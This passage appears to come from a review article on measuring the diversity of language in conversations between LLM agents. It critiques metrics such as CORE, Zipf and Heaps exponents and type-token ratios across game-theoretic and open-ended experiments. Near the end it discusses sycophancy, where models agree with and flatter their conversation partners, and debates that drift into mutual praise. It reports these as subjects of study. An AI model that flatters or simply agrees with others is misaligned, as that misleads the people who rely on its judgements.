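In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on collections of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. No measure responded to only one of these changes. The most common measure, average distance between pairs, did worse than several others, and Su and colleagues advise against it. The best measure, Graph Entropy, links the texts in a network before calculating a score. Its rank correlation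 with the true order averaged 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

These results may not carry over to games, where a dialogue contains a few dozen messages rather than 10,000 sentences. They also depend on the embedding model. Average distance was poor at detecting the number of topics and their balance with one model, and reasonably good at both with another.

### Zipf's law and Heaps' law

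Other researchers compare a text with two regularities that hold roughly for human language. For Zipf's law, one ranks the words from most to least frequent. The frequency of the word at rank *r* is then approximately

f(r) ∝ r^(−s)

with *s* close to 1 in ordinary text. If the most common word occurs 1,000 times, the second occurs about 500 times and the tenth about 100 times. A larger *s* means that a few words make up more of the text.

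There are two common ways to estimate an exponent from the same text, and they give different numbers. A researcher can fit a line to the ranked list, which gives *s*. Or a researcher can ignore the ranks and fit the distribution of frequencies, meaning how many words occur once, twice, three times and so on. In the example, 10 words occur at least 100 times and 100 words occur at least 10 times. More generally, if f is proportional to r^(−s), then the rank at which the frequency has fallen to f is proportional to f^(−1/s), and this rank is also the number of words that occur at least f times. To find how many words occur about f times, one takes the rate at which this number falls as f rises:

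number of words with frequency near f ∝ f^(−(1 + 1/s))

The second method therefore gives 1 + 1/*s*. An *s* of 1 becomes 2, an *s* of 1.25 becomes 1.8 and an *s* of 0.8 becomes 2.25. The second method's value falls as *s* rises, so a higher value means the text is less concentrated on a few words.

Pandey and colleagues state Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, but the exponents they report for their dialogues average between 1.90 and 2.03. These values are ordinary for the second method but would be extreme as values of *s*, because with *s* = 2 the most common word would make up more than 60% of the text.

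Heaps' law describes how the vocabulary grows. After *n* tokens, the number of types is roughly

V(n) = K n^β

where K and β depend on the text and β lies between 0 and 1. A high β means that new words keep appearing, but it doesn't mean that the vocabulary is large. With K = 4 and β = 0.6, a text of 1,000 words contains 252 types. With K = 2 and β = 0.68, it contains only 219.

The two laws are connected. A word usually first appears when the text is long enough for its expected count to reach about one. The expected count of the word at rank *r* is proportional to n × r^(−s), so the number of words that have appeared grows like n^(1/s). In long texts with *s* above 1, β is therefore close to 1/s, and a more concentrated vocabulary grows more slowly. If a study finds that both *s* and β are higher in one condition, that is a reason to check how the researchers estimated the exponents.

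### Longer texts look less varied

The type-token ratio falls as a text grows because new words appear less and less often. The next table shows this for a writer whose habits never change and whose text follows Heaps' law with K = 4 and β = 0.6.

| Tokens | Types | Type-token ratio | Moving window of 100 words | Expectation-adjusted distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
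| 1,000 | 252 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1,005 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

An agent that writes 1,000 words would thus seem much less varied than one that writes 100, even if their texts differed only in length. Shaib and colleagues found the same effect in human writing. News articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, while their much shorter summaries had a ratio of 2.28, which makes the articles look more repetitive. When all texts were the same length, the ratios were 2.27 and 2.19, so the gap shrank by about three quarters.

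The last column of the table contains a correction by Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. They divide the number of types N by the number one would expect from drawing C tokens at random from a vocabulary of V equally common words:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

This score depends on length in short texts, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as independent of length. When C is much smaller than V, a random draw hardly ever picks the same word twice, so the expected number of types is close to C and the corrected score is almost the same as the type-token ratio. With Liu and colleagues' vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the score in the table only levels off at around 10,000 words, which is far longer than most dialogues between agents. They tested the score on sets of 2,000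 sentences, where it was stable for film subtitles but fell with length for Twitter posts.

Liu and colleagues also asked people to rate the diversity of responses from ten dialogue systems. The correlation with these ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.60 on another. With only ten systems, such small gains could easily be due to chance.

Length affects comparisons between agents as well. If two agents with identical habits pick words at random from the same 1,000 and each writes 100 words, they will have few words in common, and the distance between their vocabularies will be about 0.91. The distance falls to about 0.5 when each writes 1,000 words and about 0.09 when each writes 10,000. Agents that write more would therefore seem to have more similar styles. Scores that compare whole messages depend on the number of messages instead. Each additional message adds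 possible matches for self-BLEU, and the Vendi score can't exceed the number of messages.

The safest remedy is to compare equal amounts of text, with the same number of messages where the measure depends on it. A moving window does this for measures based on single words. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest works for any measure, but Shaib and colleagues point out that it hides repetition towards the end of longer texts. This is a serious drawback for games, because a conversation may start well and fall into a loop later. Taking samples of equal length from the beginning, middle and end would keep evidence of that later repetition.

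### Is a low score a fault?

Researchers began to measure the diversity of dialogue systems' replies because many systems gave the same bland reply, such as "I don't know", to almost anything. Low diversity was a sign of poor quality. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, makes a broader case against low diversity. Models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data, and training them to follow instructions narrows their output further. Rare things disappear, including unusual ideas, unlikely but dangerous events and the experiences of minorities. People often call this mode collapse, though Rios-Sialer notes that they use the term loosely for many different effects.

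Rios-Sialer also argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context. In a conversation, the context can make repetition useful. Brennan and Clark showed in 1996 that people who repeatedly refer to the same object settle on a shared name for it. A pair might start with "the tall blue gate next to the old mill" and end up with "blue gate". Their later messages contain fewer different words and resemble each other more, so most of the scores above would fall even though the pair communicates more efficiently.

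Pandey and colleagues treat low scores as a sign of mode collapse, but they also attribute the repeated words in cooperative dialogues to agents "converging" on a shared vocabulary. Either would produce the same repetition, so their scores cannot distinguish between the two.

Besides poor training and agreement, a third possible reason that a conversation between agents becomes narrower over time is that each agent keeps reading similar text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point. It tends to fall as a model continues its own text. When Yang replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones, the branching factor jumped and then usually fell again, both in base models, which are trained only to continue text, and in instruction-tuned models, where it was much lower throughout. However, Yang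 tested models that wrote alone, not agents in conversation.

Yang found no consistent correlation between the branching factor and distinct-n. The branching factor describes the range of text a model could write, while distinct-n describes the text it did write. Mode collapse is a property of the model, so one repetitive dialogue is weak evidence of it.

A researcher could separate the explanations by changing an agent's partner halfway through the game. If two agents have agreed on the name "blue gate", the remaining agent should go back to a longer description or explain the name, because the newcomer does not know it. An agent that has fallen into a loop would keep using the name as before. The newcomer must not see the earlier messages, or it could learn the name from them. The same game with a scripted partner, or with one model writing both sides, would show how much of the narrowing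 happens without any need to agree.

Suddenly changing the agents' payoffs would also help show whether their repetition serves a purpose. If they keep sending the same messages after the change, it no longer does. In Yang's tests, the branching factor was higher after feedback that disrupted a model's plan than after feedback that confirmed it, but the difference was close to zero in some of the most heavily trained models.

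The researcher would also need a task that agents can succeed or fail at, and a record of how well they do. Agents that have agreed on a name should need fewer words to achieve the same result, and replacing that name with an unfamiliar one should make the listener perform worse. Neither is true of an empty phrase.

Repeated games can help show whether agents settle on names through interaction or use stock phrases from training. If pairs settle on names through interaction, different pairs should often choose different names, so variety would be low within each game but high between games. Stock phrases would recur in every game. However, identical wording across games does not rule out agreement, because in the naming game every group of Llama 3 agents settled on the same letter through interaction.

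## Measurements of language diversity in game settings

Pandey and colleagues propose CORE (Conversational Robustness Evaluation), a score that combines several of these measures into one number. A dialogue scores high if its messages cover several themes, repeat few phrases and differ in meaning from neighbouring messages.

### How CORE works

The score is a product of three factors, each between 0 and 1:

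CORE = (H / log K_max) × (1 − R)^α × (1 − S)^β

H is the entropy of the dialogue's "modes", which are groups of messages with a similar theme or behaviour, and K_max is the largest number of modes allowed. R is the share of n-grams that occur more than once. S is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive messages. The powers α and β are the Zipf and Heaps exponents of the generated text.

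Suppose half of a dialogue's messages belong to one mode and a quarter to each of two others, and K_max is 4. The entropy is 1.04 and log 4 is 1.39, so the first factor is 0.75. If 30% of the n-grams recur and α is 2, the second factor is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If neighbouring messages have an average similarity of 0.6 and β is 0.6, the third factor is (1 − 0.6)^0.6 = 0.58. The score is 0.75 × 0.49 × 0.58, or about 0.21.

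CORE multiplies its factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The looping dialogue about sharing water scores zero if one counts pairs of words, because every pair in it occurs at least twice, although its distinct-2 was 0.30. CORE's repetition factor is the same whether everything in a dialogue occurs twice or a hundred times.

Pandey and colleagues leave out several settings needed to reproduce a score. They do not give the method that sorts messages into modes, the value of K_max or the length of the n-grams, and they mention Sentence-BERT only as an example of an embedding model. The front page of their code repository doesn't give these settings either, though the code presumably contains them. These settings can change a score a lot. For example, with K_max at 10 instead of 4, the dialogue above would score 0.13 instead of 0.21.

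The exponents, which Pandey and colleagues use to allow for each model's normal way of writing, are a stranger choice. Because 1 − S is below 1, a higher power makes it smaller, so a text whose vocabulary grows faster gets a lower score. In the example, raising β from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers CORE from 0.23 to 0.18. The Zipf exponents of individual pairs range from 1.43 to 2.41, and in the same example those two values would give scores of 0.26 and 0.18. The scores of two dialogues with identical modes, repetition and similarity can therefore differ by almost a third because of the exponents.

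### Eight models and three prompts

The study covers eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three families (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma) appear in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, and the other two models are Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Each model talked to itself and to all the others, in both orders, making 64 pairs. Every pair held 30 dialogues under each of three prompts, or 5,760 dialogues in total. Each dialogue had ten turns of at most 128 tokens.

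Pandey and colleagues define their conditions in terms of game theory. Cooperative agents share a utility function, competitive agents have opposed ones, and neutral agents have unrelated ones. The agents are not given these functions, only a one-sentence prompt about a puzzle, a negotiation or a casual chat. The cooperative prompt does not contain an actual puzzle, so the agents make one up. In one published sample they search an imaginary grid for a hidden message, and in another they congratulate each other on finding imaginary jigsaw pieces.

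The table shows the averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The word counts are for all 30 dialogues of a pair together.

| | Cooperative | Competitive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.163 (0.158) | 0.155 (0.157) | 0.247 (0.188) |
| Highest CORE of any dialogue | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.866 |
| Zipf exponent | 2.03 (0.21) | 1.97 (0.17) | 1.90 (0.14) |
| Heaps exponent | 0.604 (0.101) | 0.600 (0.098) | 0.637 (0.061) |
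| Different words | 1,059 (443) | 1,163 (497) | 1,699 (665) |

Neutral dialogues score consistently higher than the other two kinds. In the published grid of averages, they score higher than cooperative dialogues in 58 of the 64 pairs, and higher than competitive ones in 58 as well. The difference between cooperative and competitive dialogues is much less clear. Cooperative dialogues score higher in 38 pairs and lower in 22, and the means differ by only 0.008. Pandey and colleagues describe the scores as falling progressively from neutral to cooperative to competitive, but they publish no significance test for CORE.

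The neutral result is also weak evidence about the effect of incentives, because the prompts change the topic as well as the relationship between the agents. The most frequent words in the cooperative dialogues include "puzzle", "together" and "solve", all of which are in the prompt. Competitive agents often wrote "offer" and "price", as expected in a negotiation. The neutral prompt tells the agents to have an open-ended conversation with no agenda, which is close to telling them to vary what they say.

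Pandey and colleagues suggest that cooperative agents converge on a shared vocabulary. In the conference version of their paper, they support this with accommodation theory, which describes how people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. Testing for accommodation would require checking whether one agent adopts words the other has used. Pandey and colleagues pooled both agents' words in one text before fitting the exponents, so the exponents can't show who adapted to whom.

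A better test would keep the story the same and change the payoffs. Lorè and colleagues did this when they studied models' choices, combining each of four games with the same six cover stories. Measuring the diversity of messages in such an experiment could show whether the wording depends on the payoffs, the story or both.

### Models differ more than prompts

In self-play, where a model talks to a copy of itself, the choice of model makes a far bigger difference than the prompt. The next table gives each model's average CORE in self-play, with the number of different words in brackets.

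| Model | Cooperative | Competitive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.03 (434) | 0.05 (457) | 0.08 (621) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.06 (824) | 0.08 (1,120) | 0.29 (1,925) |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.06 (436) | 0.06 (578) | 0.09 (565) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 (1,210) | 0.21 (1,266) | 0.45 (2,299) |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.05 (460) | 0.02 (505) | 0.07 (628) |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.18 (809) | 0.26 (922) | 0.28 (908) |
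| Qwen 3 8B | 0.20 (1,358) | 0.18 (1,467) | 0.24 (2,714) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.42 (2,110) | 0.39 (2,399) | 0.46 (2,651) |

Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored higher in its worst condition than base Llama, Mistral or Gemma did in their best. In the grid for all 64 pairs, the row for Qwen 2.5 Instruct averages 0.36 over all partners and prompts, and the row for base Llama averages 0.11. This gap of about 0.26 is nearly three times the gap between the neutral and competitive prompts.

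Base models get low CORE scores mostly because their dialogues fall into loops. In one competitive dialogue between base Mistral and base Llama, the agents keep repeating the same two sentences, and the dialogue scores 0.004. Once a transcript starts to repeat, a base model is likely to continue the pattern. CORE detects these loops well, but they are a known weakness of base models and would probably occur without any competition or cooperation.

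Yang's branching factor gave the opposite result, with instruction-tuned models having fewer plausible next tokens than base models. The two results are compatible, because a base model may have many ways to continue at the start of a conversation and still get stuck in one of them. An instruction-tuned model may write similar openings every time and then continue without getting stuck. CORE's published scores are for single dialogues, so they would not detect a model that has the same conversation 30 times.

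Pandey and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models show less variety than base models when they talk to other models, and more when they talk to themselves. Their CORE scores contradict the first claim. When two different base models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families talked to each other, the average score was 0.05 with the cooperative prompt, 0.04 with the competitive one and 0.09 with the neutral one. The instruction-tuned versions averaged 0.20, 0.20 and 0.28 with the same prompts.

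The average scores for self-play are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.25, practically the same as for all pairs. On this measure, copies of one model did not agree or repeat themselves more than different models playing together.

### What the exponents show

Pandey and colleagues write in their summary that cooperative dialogues have higher Heaps exponents than competitive ones, which would mean that their vocabulary grows faster. The difference is 0.004, with a p-value of 0.84 in their own test, so there is no evidence that the two exponents differ. The exponent for neutral dialogues is significantly higher than the other two, although in the main text they group neutral with competitive dialogues as having lower exponents. Cooperative dialogues also contain the fewest different words.

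The Heaps exponent was above 0.8 seven times with the cooperative or competitive prompt, and the CORE score was 0.06 or less each time, so a high exponent is not a sign of rich language in this study. The highest exponent, 1.01, exceeds the upper limit of 1 that Pandey and colleagues state for Heaps' law.

This is probably because they joined a pair's 30 dialogues into one text before fitting the curve. If each dialogue repeated a single sentence, but a different one from every other dialogue, each new dialogue would add about as many new words as the last. The vocabulary would then grow in proportion to the text, and the exponent would be close to 1 even though every dialogue was as repetitive as possible. This could also explain why base models have higher Heaps exponents than instruction-tuned ones in mixed pairs, which led Pandey and colleagues to call base models more varied.

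The meaning of the Zipf exponents depends on how they were fitted. Pandey and colleagues interpret their higher cooperative exponent as heavier use of a few common words, which is right only if they fitted word frequency against rank. If they fitted the distribution of word frequencies, as values near 2 suggest, a higher exponent means less heavy use of a few common words.

The first reading is very unlikely. If frequency fell with the square of the rank, the top word would have to occur 1,059², or about 1.1 million, times for the word at rank 1,059 to occur once. But thirty dialogues of ten turns, with at most 128 tokens per turn, contain at most 38,400 tokens. In the published graphs, ranks and frequencies both go up to about a thousand, which suggests a slope near 1. The paper's list of software also includes the package introduced in *powerlaw* (2013), which fits probability distributions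 to data.

If the averages come from fitting the distribution of frequencies, they can be converted with *s* = 1/(α − 1) to rank exponents of about 0.97 for cooperative dialogues, 1.03 for competitive ones and 1.11 for neutral ones. All three are ordinary for human language. Their order is the reverse of the averages' order, so cooperative dialogues would rely least on a few common words. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't describe the fit. A steep slope is still possible if the fit covered only some of the words.

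The significance tests for these exponents overstate the evidence for a difference. The difference between the cooperative and competitive Zipf exponents has a p-value of 0.037, which rises to 0.11 after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. The tests also treat the 64 model pairs as independent, although each model appears in 15 of them.

Text length is a further problem. Turns have an upper limit but no fixed length, so some texts may be several times longer than others, and the paper gives no total word counts to check this. With a Heaps exponent of 0.6, a text needs to be only 2.2 times as long to contain 1,699 different words instead of 1,059, so longer neutral dialogues could explain the whole difference in vocabulary. Greater length lowers CORE scores, because more n-grams recur in a longer text. The neutral dialogues' higher CORE scores would therefore be even more notable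 if those dialogues were longer. Pandey and colleagues did divide some other counts, such as words of agreement and hedging, by dialogue length.

### High scores and good conversations

Pandey and colleagues present CORE as a measure of interaction quality, but they did not ask people to rate the dialogues. Their highest-scoring dialogue (0.866) suggests why human ratings matter. In it, Qwen 2.5 Instruct and base Mistral recommend thrillers to each other and say goodbye. Then one of them writes an instruction to compose a story about time travel, and the two spend the remaining 14 messages telling it. This break probably raised the score, since a new topic adds a mode, brings new phrases and lowers the similarity between messages. By the same logic, unrelated sentences from an encyclopedia would score close to 1.

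This dialogue also has at least 34 messages, although the design allows ten turns. The models may sometimes have written several lines in one turn, including their partner's. If so, CORE is partly measuring exchanges in which one model wrote both sides.

Pandey and colleagues' graph of CORE scores can't show whether conversations become more repetitive as they go on. They describe the analysis as following CORE from turn to turn and report that scores stay stable, but the graph plots the 30 dialogues in order of index number. Each dialogue starts afresh from the prompt, so there is no reason for the tenth to differ from the first.

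In *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation*, Shi and Hollifield (2025) compared CORE with an outcome that affected the agents. They had groups of five GPT-4o mini agents invent trading formulas and apply them to real share prices from January 2024 to September 2025. Each month, the simulation gave more capital to agents with higher returns. The agents worked in isolation, saw a ranking, or talked in one of three ways: collaboratively, competitively, or collaboratively with a ranking. The researchers ran each arrangement 30 times on each of three groups of shares.

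Across the nine combinations of conversation type and share group, the correlation between final CORE scores and returns was 0.04. Nine points are too few to show much, and the large differences in return between share groups could hide any relationship. Even agents that worked in isolation earned 95% on technology shares, compared with 38% on the general group. Within the technology and finance groups, the conversation type with the highest CORE score had the lowest return, but with only three types in each group this could easily be chance.

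Shi and Hollifield also found that returns improved more, relative to isolated agents, where CORE fell over the 21 months (a correlation of −0.54). They suggest that falling diversity means agents are settling on strategies that work. This is a plausible reading, and it treats low diversity as a sign of success rather than a fault. However, with nine data points, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

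The data may also contain a mistake. All nine CORE scores for the first month match, to three decimal places, another table's figures for how similar the agents' initial strategies were. These are different quantities and should not match. The correlation with changes in CORE depends on the first-month scores, so relying on it is unsafe until somebody has checked them. The correlation with final scores does not have this problem.

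Other researchers have used the idea behind CORE more than the score itself. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), a test of scientific agents that work with simulated researchers, cites CORE as a reason to watch for repetition but uses a simpler measure, the share of an agent's text that repeats its earlier wording. This share ranged from 8% to 16% depending on the simulated researcher's persona.

### Messages in games with payoffs

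In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used real games but much simpler measures of text. They extended FAIRGAME, their software for running games between models, so that each agent sends one message before every choice. Each game was between two copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick.

In their prisoner's dilemma, agents receive penalties, so lower numbers are better. In the standard version, each agent gets 6 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. Two other versions change the penalties for mutual defection and mutual cooperation to 8 and 5, or to 8 and 2. The second game is the battle of the sexes, with the same rewards as in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

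The agents played in English, Arabic or Vietnamese, and native speakers checked the translated prompts. Each game lasted one round or ten, and the agents were or were not told the number of rounds. Each agent had a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality that was hidden from the other agent. Ten repetitions of each combination, with and without messages, gave 4,320 games of prisoner's dilemma and about 1,440 games of battle of the sexes. The agents sent 31,680 messages.

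Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but their results are mixed. Messages lowered the total penalties of Llama agents in Arabic and in most of the English games, but raised them in Vietnamese. GPT-4o agents' penalties rose slightly with messages in all three languages. Over ten rounds, Llama agents kept cooperating more steadily with messages than without them, while GPT-4o agents defected more and more in both cases.

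Total penalties are also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In the version with penalties of 8 and 5, the total is 10 both when two agents cooperate and when one defects and the other cooperates. The total would therefore fall by the same amount whether messages turned mutual defection into exploitation or into mutual cooperation.

In the battle of the sexes, messages often made coordination worse. Without messages, GPT-4o agents disagreed almost completely at first and improved considerably over ten rounds, but with messages they improved only a little. Llama agents did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, and often slightly worse in English and Arabic. There were a third as many of these games as prisoner's dilemmas, and the confidence intervals are wide.

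Results by language are hard to generalise. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) compares negotiations in Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi with a baseline. In one set of results, the first player's payoff varied significantly across the four conditions. After correction for multiple tests, the only two conditions that differed significantly from each other were Gujarati and Punjabi.

### Message length and frequent words

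Buscemi and colleagues measured the messages mainly by their length. The next table gives the average number of characters in the prisoner's dilemma. Each language's row averages over games with a known and an unknown number of rounds.

| | Llama, ten rounds | Llama, one round | GPT-4o, ten rounds | GPT-4o, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 579 | 290 | 399 | 203 |
| English | 667 | 345 | 508 | 267 |
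| Vietnamese | 713 | 333 | 562 | 298 |
| Two cooperative agents | 670 | 361 | 454 | 296 |
| One cooperative, one selfish | 663 | 328 | 513 | 269 |
| Two selfish agents | 627 | 278 | 503 | 203 |

The differences between languages may have nothing to do with strategy. Buscemi and colleagues point out that written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so the same message takes fewer characters.

They write that cooperative pairs send longer messages than selfish ones, and that GPT-4o follows this pattern less strongly than Llama. But in repeated games, GPT-4o's selfish pairs wrote longer messages than its cooperative pairs, at 503 characters per message compared with 454. The same was true in the battle of the sexes, where selfish pairs wrote 526 characters and cooperative pairs 465. GPT-4o's cooperative pairs wrote more only in one-round games. Selfish agents in repeated games may have more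 to explain, or may need more words to persuade their partners, but message length alone can't show this.

When GPT-4o knew the number of rounds, it wrote less in all three languages, by 24 to 41 characters in repeated games. Llama wrote about 30 characters more in English and Arabic and about 20 fewer in Vietnamese. Buscemi and colleagues interpret Llama's longer messages as planning ahead and GPT-4o's shorter ones as a focus on execution. Supporting either explanation would require examining the content of the messages.

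Messages became much longer from the first round to the second and stayed about the same length from the third. Buscemi and colleagues interpret the rise as an early phase of strategic signalling. A simpler explanation is that the agents have only the rules to discuss in the first round, but can comment on each other's moves from the second. This would also explain why messages in one-round games are about half as long as in repeated games. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), which reports 720 negotiation games, the agents instead wrote shorter responses as the game went on, so message length does not develop the same way in every game.

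Buscemi and colleagues found no consistent link between the size of the penalties and message length, but their figures for this comparison don't match their other figures. For Llama in repeated games, the average over the three versions of the dilemma is 555 characters, while the averages over languages and over personalities are both 653. All three should be equal if they cover the same messages, so the comparison between payoffs may rest on different data.

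Buscemi and colleagues also list the most frequent words, after removing common words and terms such as "Option A". In English, these were "penalty", "trust", "let", "good" and "outcome" for the prisoner's dilemma, and "time", "preference", "think", "final" and "appreciate" for the battle of the sexes. The Vietnamese word for "together" was among the top five in both games. They take the lists as evidence that models adapt their language to the incentives. Part of this adaptation is copying the game's own terms, as with "puzzle" in CORE's cooperative dialogues. The Arabic and Vietnamese lists include the word for "penalty" in the prisoner's dilemma, which counts penalties, and the word for "reward" in the battle of the sexes, which counts rewards.

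Average message length and lists of frequent words don't measure how varied the messages are. Ten copies of one 600-character message could give the same results on both measures as ten different messages.

### Entropy of numbers and moves

Some studies from 2026 calculate diversity scores, but not for ordinary sentences. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of agents play four games with payoffs and send each other numbers. The study measures the entropy of these numbers in three ways. Entropy was highest for random numbers from an outside source, lower for numbers the models produced when asked for random ones, and lowest for numbers the agents sent to communicate. The order was the same in all four games, with one round or many.

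One of the three measures, Rényi-2 entropy, is −log Σp², where *p* is each symbol's share of the messages. The sum is the chance that two messages picked at random are the same. In one set of one-round games in the October version of *When Numbers Start Talking*, 39 different symbols occurred, but "1" and "0" made up 42% and 41% of the messages. The chance of a match is at least 0.42² + 0.41² = 0.34, which corresponds to at most 2.9 equally common symbols.

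Entropy was this low because the agents were mostly copying numbers from the payoff table, rather than developing a compact code. In one repeated game, an agent sent "3" before cooperating in the first five rounds and also sent it in two later rounds in which it defected. Play drifted towards mutual defection while the messages hardly changed, so a diversity score for the messages would have stayed nearly constant.

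*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) shows that variety can be misleading in the other direction. Five agents with different interests negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent picks one of five actions (support, oppose, concede, make a counter-offer or leave) and adds a short explanation. If the agents do not agree, an authority decides. Andric divides the entropy of the actions by log₂ 5, so a negotiation scores 0 if the agents always choose the same action and 1 if they use all five equally often.

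In a scenario about rationing electricity, all 15 negotiations between DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning switched on ended without agreement, although the model scored well on this measure. Its mix of actions was varied, its agents softened their positions in 93% of the negotiations, and no two negotiations followed the same path. Of the 315 negotiations in which agents had no structured notes about the bargaining, 314 ended without agreement. When agents kept a private record of concessions and open issues, 43 of 45 negotiations between Gemini agents and 41 of 45 between DeepSeek agents ended in agreement.

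Refusing to agree might be reasonable, since there is no penalty when the authority steps in. Andric replies that simple programmed negotiators reached agreement in most runs under the same rules. This proves that agreement was possible, but we can't calculate whether it would have been better for the agents, because they have no numerical payoffs. A researcher who scored diversity only by the variety of moves within each negotiation, or by comparing the paths, would have missed that every negotiation ended the same way.

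Some studies also measure variety in what messages are meant to achieve. Tirapongprasert and colleagues sorted messages into categories such as promises to cooperate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) takes 1,000 negotiation phases from games between people, has language models negotiate, and uses another model to label the tactics in each message. The models' mix of tactics differed substantially from the human one, and Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest. This comparison depends on the labelling model's judgements, but it is less sensitive to paraphrase than word counts are, because two differently worded threats still count as the same tactic.

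Nobody seems to have published a study that measures the variety of ordinary-language messages in a game with a payoff table and relates it to the agents' moves. Buscemi and colleagues' 31,680 messages could be used for such a study, because they come with the choices that followed them, and the payoffs vary while the other rules stay the same. Scoring each agent separately on samples of equal length could show whether agents that cooperate write more repetitively than agents that defect, and whether the repetition comes before or after the cooperation.

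## Conversation without payoffs, in experiments and on a public platform

Language models can begin to repeat themselves or agree with each other even in conversations without payoffs. When this happens in a game, the payoffs may not be the cause, so a study of language in games needs conversations without payoffs for comparison. CORE's neutral condition provides one, but its dialogues are short and its prompt also changes the topic. Two experiments from 2026 followed conversations without payoffs for longer, and a third study examined agents on a public platform.

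### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, put three copies of a model in a conversation with no topic, task or reward. They told each agent in the prompt that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could take any action it wanted. In every round the agents spoke in random order. Another model judged whether a remark was meant for the others, and if so, the harness passed it on and they replied. The agents could see recent messages, and the harness retrieved older ones from a memory. The researchers ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

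Kong and colleagues report what they call semantic collapse, in which the agents keep using new words, but the range of meanings narrows and separate conversations stay close in meaning.

The claim about new words is based on the number of different words used so far, which can never fall. The rate of new words fell from 4.7 per 100 words in the first 200 rounds to 0.7 in the last 200. Putting the same words in random order would have given 0.35 in those last rounds, so the vocabulary was still changing a little. Many rare words from the early rounds also disappeared within 200 rounds, while nearly all the common ones stayed in use. Some of this loss would happen by chance, because a word that comes up once every 40 rounds on average has only a 22% chance of appearing in any given ten rounds.

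To track changes in meaning, Kong and colleagues divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and compared the blocks' embeddings. The second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 away from the first block, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. This does not show narrowing by itself, because a conversation could cover many subjects that are all equally far from its beginning. Two other measures test for narrowing directly. The Vendi score of ten short text samples fell only slightly between the first and last thirds of a conversation, from 7.2 to 7.0. The effective number of topics per block, estimated with a model that sorts words into topics, fell more clearly, from 2.4 to 1.6.

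The agents' conversations were narrow from the start, so "collapse" overstates how much they changed. Kong and colleagues gave agents six questions from the discussion site Reddit and compared their conversations with the human comments, using 20,000 tokens of each. Out of 20 passages, the human discussions contained the equivalent of 11.2 different ones and the agents' conversations 5.0. The agents' conversations became less varied as they went on, but only by about a twentieth of this gap. Reddit threads have many more contributors than the three agents in each conversation, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 6.3 passages to 4.5.

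The lack of a set topic may partly explain why the conversations in the main experiment were narrow. Phi-4's agents, for instance, mostly wrote about clarifying tasks, structuring responses and giving feedback, as an assistant might before being given a task.

### Attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of change, most of them over 200 rounds with three conversations per condition. They gave the agents different personas, told them not to repeat themselves, removed their memory and mixed models. None of these changes reliably widened the range of meanings.

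One possible cause of the convergence was sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with and flatter whoever they are talking to. Kong and colleagues altered the internal activations of Llama 3 8B, which reduced this tendency by 58%, and the conversations converged as before. They ran only three conversations per condition on one small, old model, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A single agent reading only its own earlier text, with no one else to please, also moved away from its starting point at first and then levelled off, which is better evidence that sycophancy is not the main cause. The levelling off therefore doesn't require interaction, and would not count as emergent if the term means existing only between agents.

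Two of the changes also show that a diversity score needs a check that the text still makes sense, because nonsense can raise or lower the score. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary 36-fold. But the distance from the first block fell from 0.15 to 0.02, because the agents wrote gibberish throughout and one block of gibberish resembles another. Training a small Qwen model to move away from earlier meanings made separate conversations less alike, but only because the agents in each one repeated different nonsense.

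### Debates that end in praise

An attractor is a state that a dynamical system tends to settle into from many starting points. In the best-known example from conversations between models, which Anthropic reported in 2025, copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates about subjects such as school uniforms and the death penalty. One agent received reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. The debates used self-play and 17 pairings of seven models.

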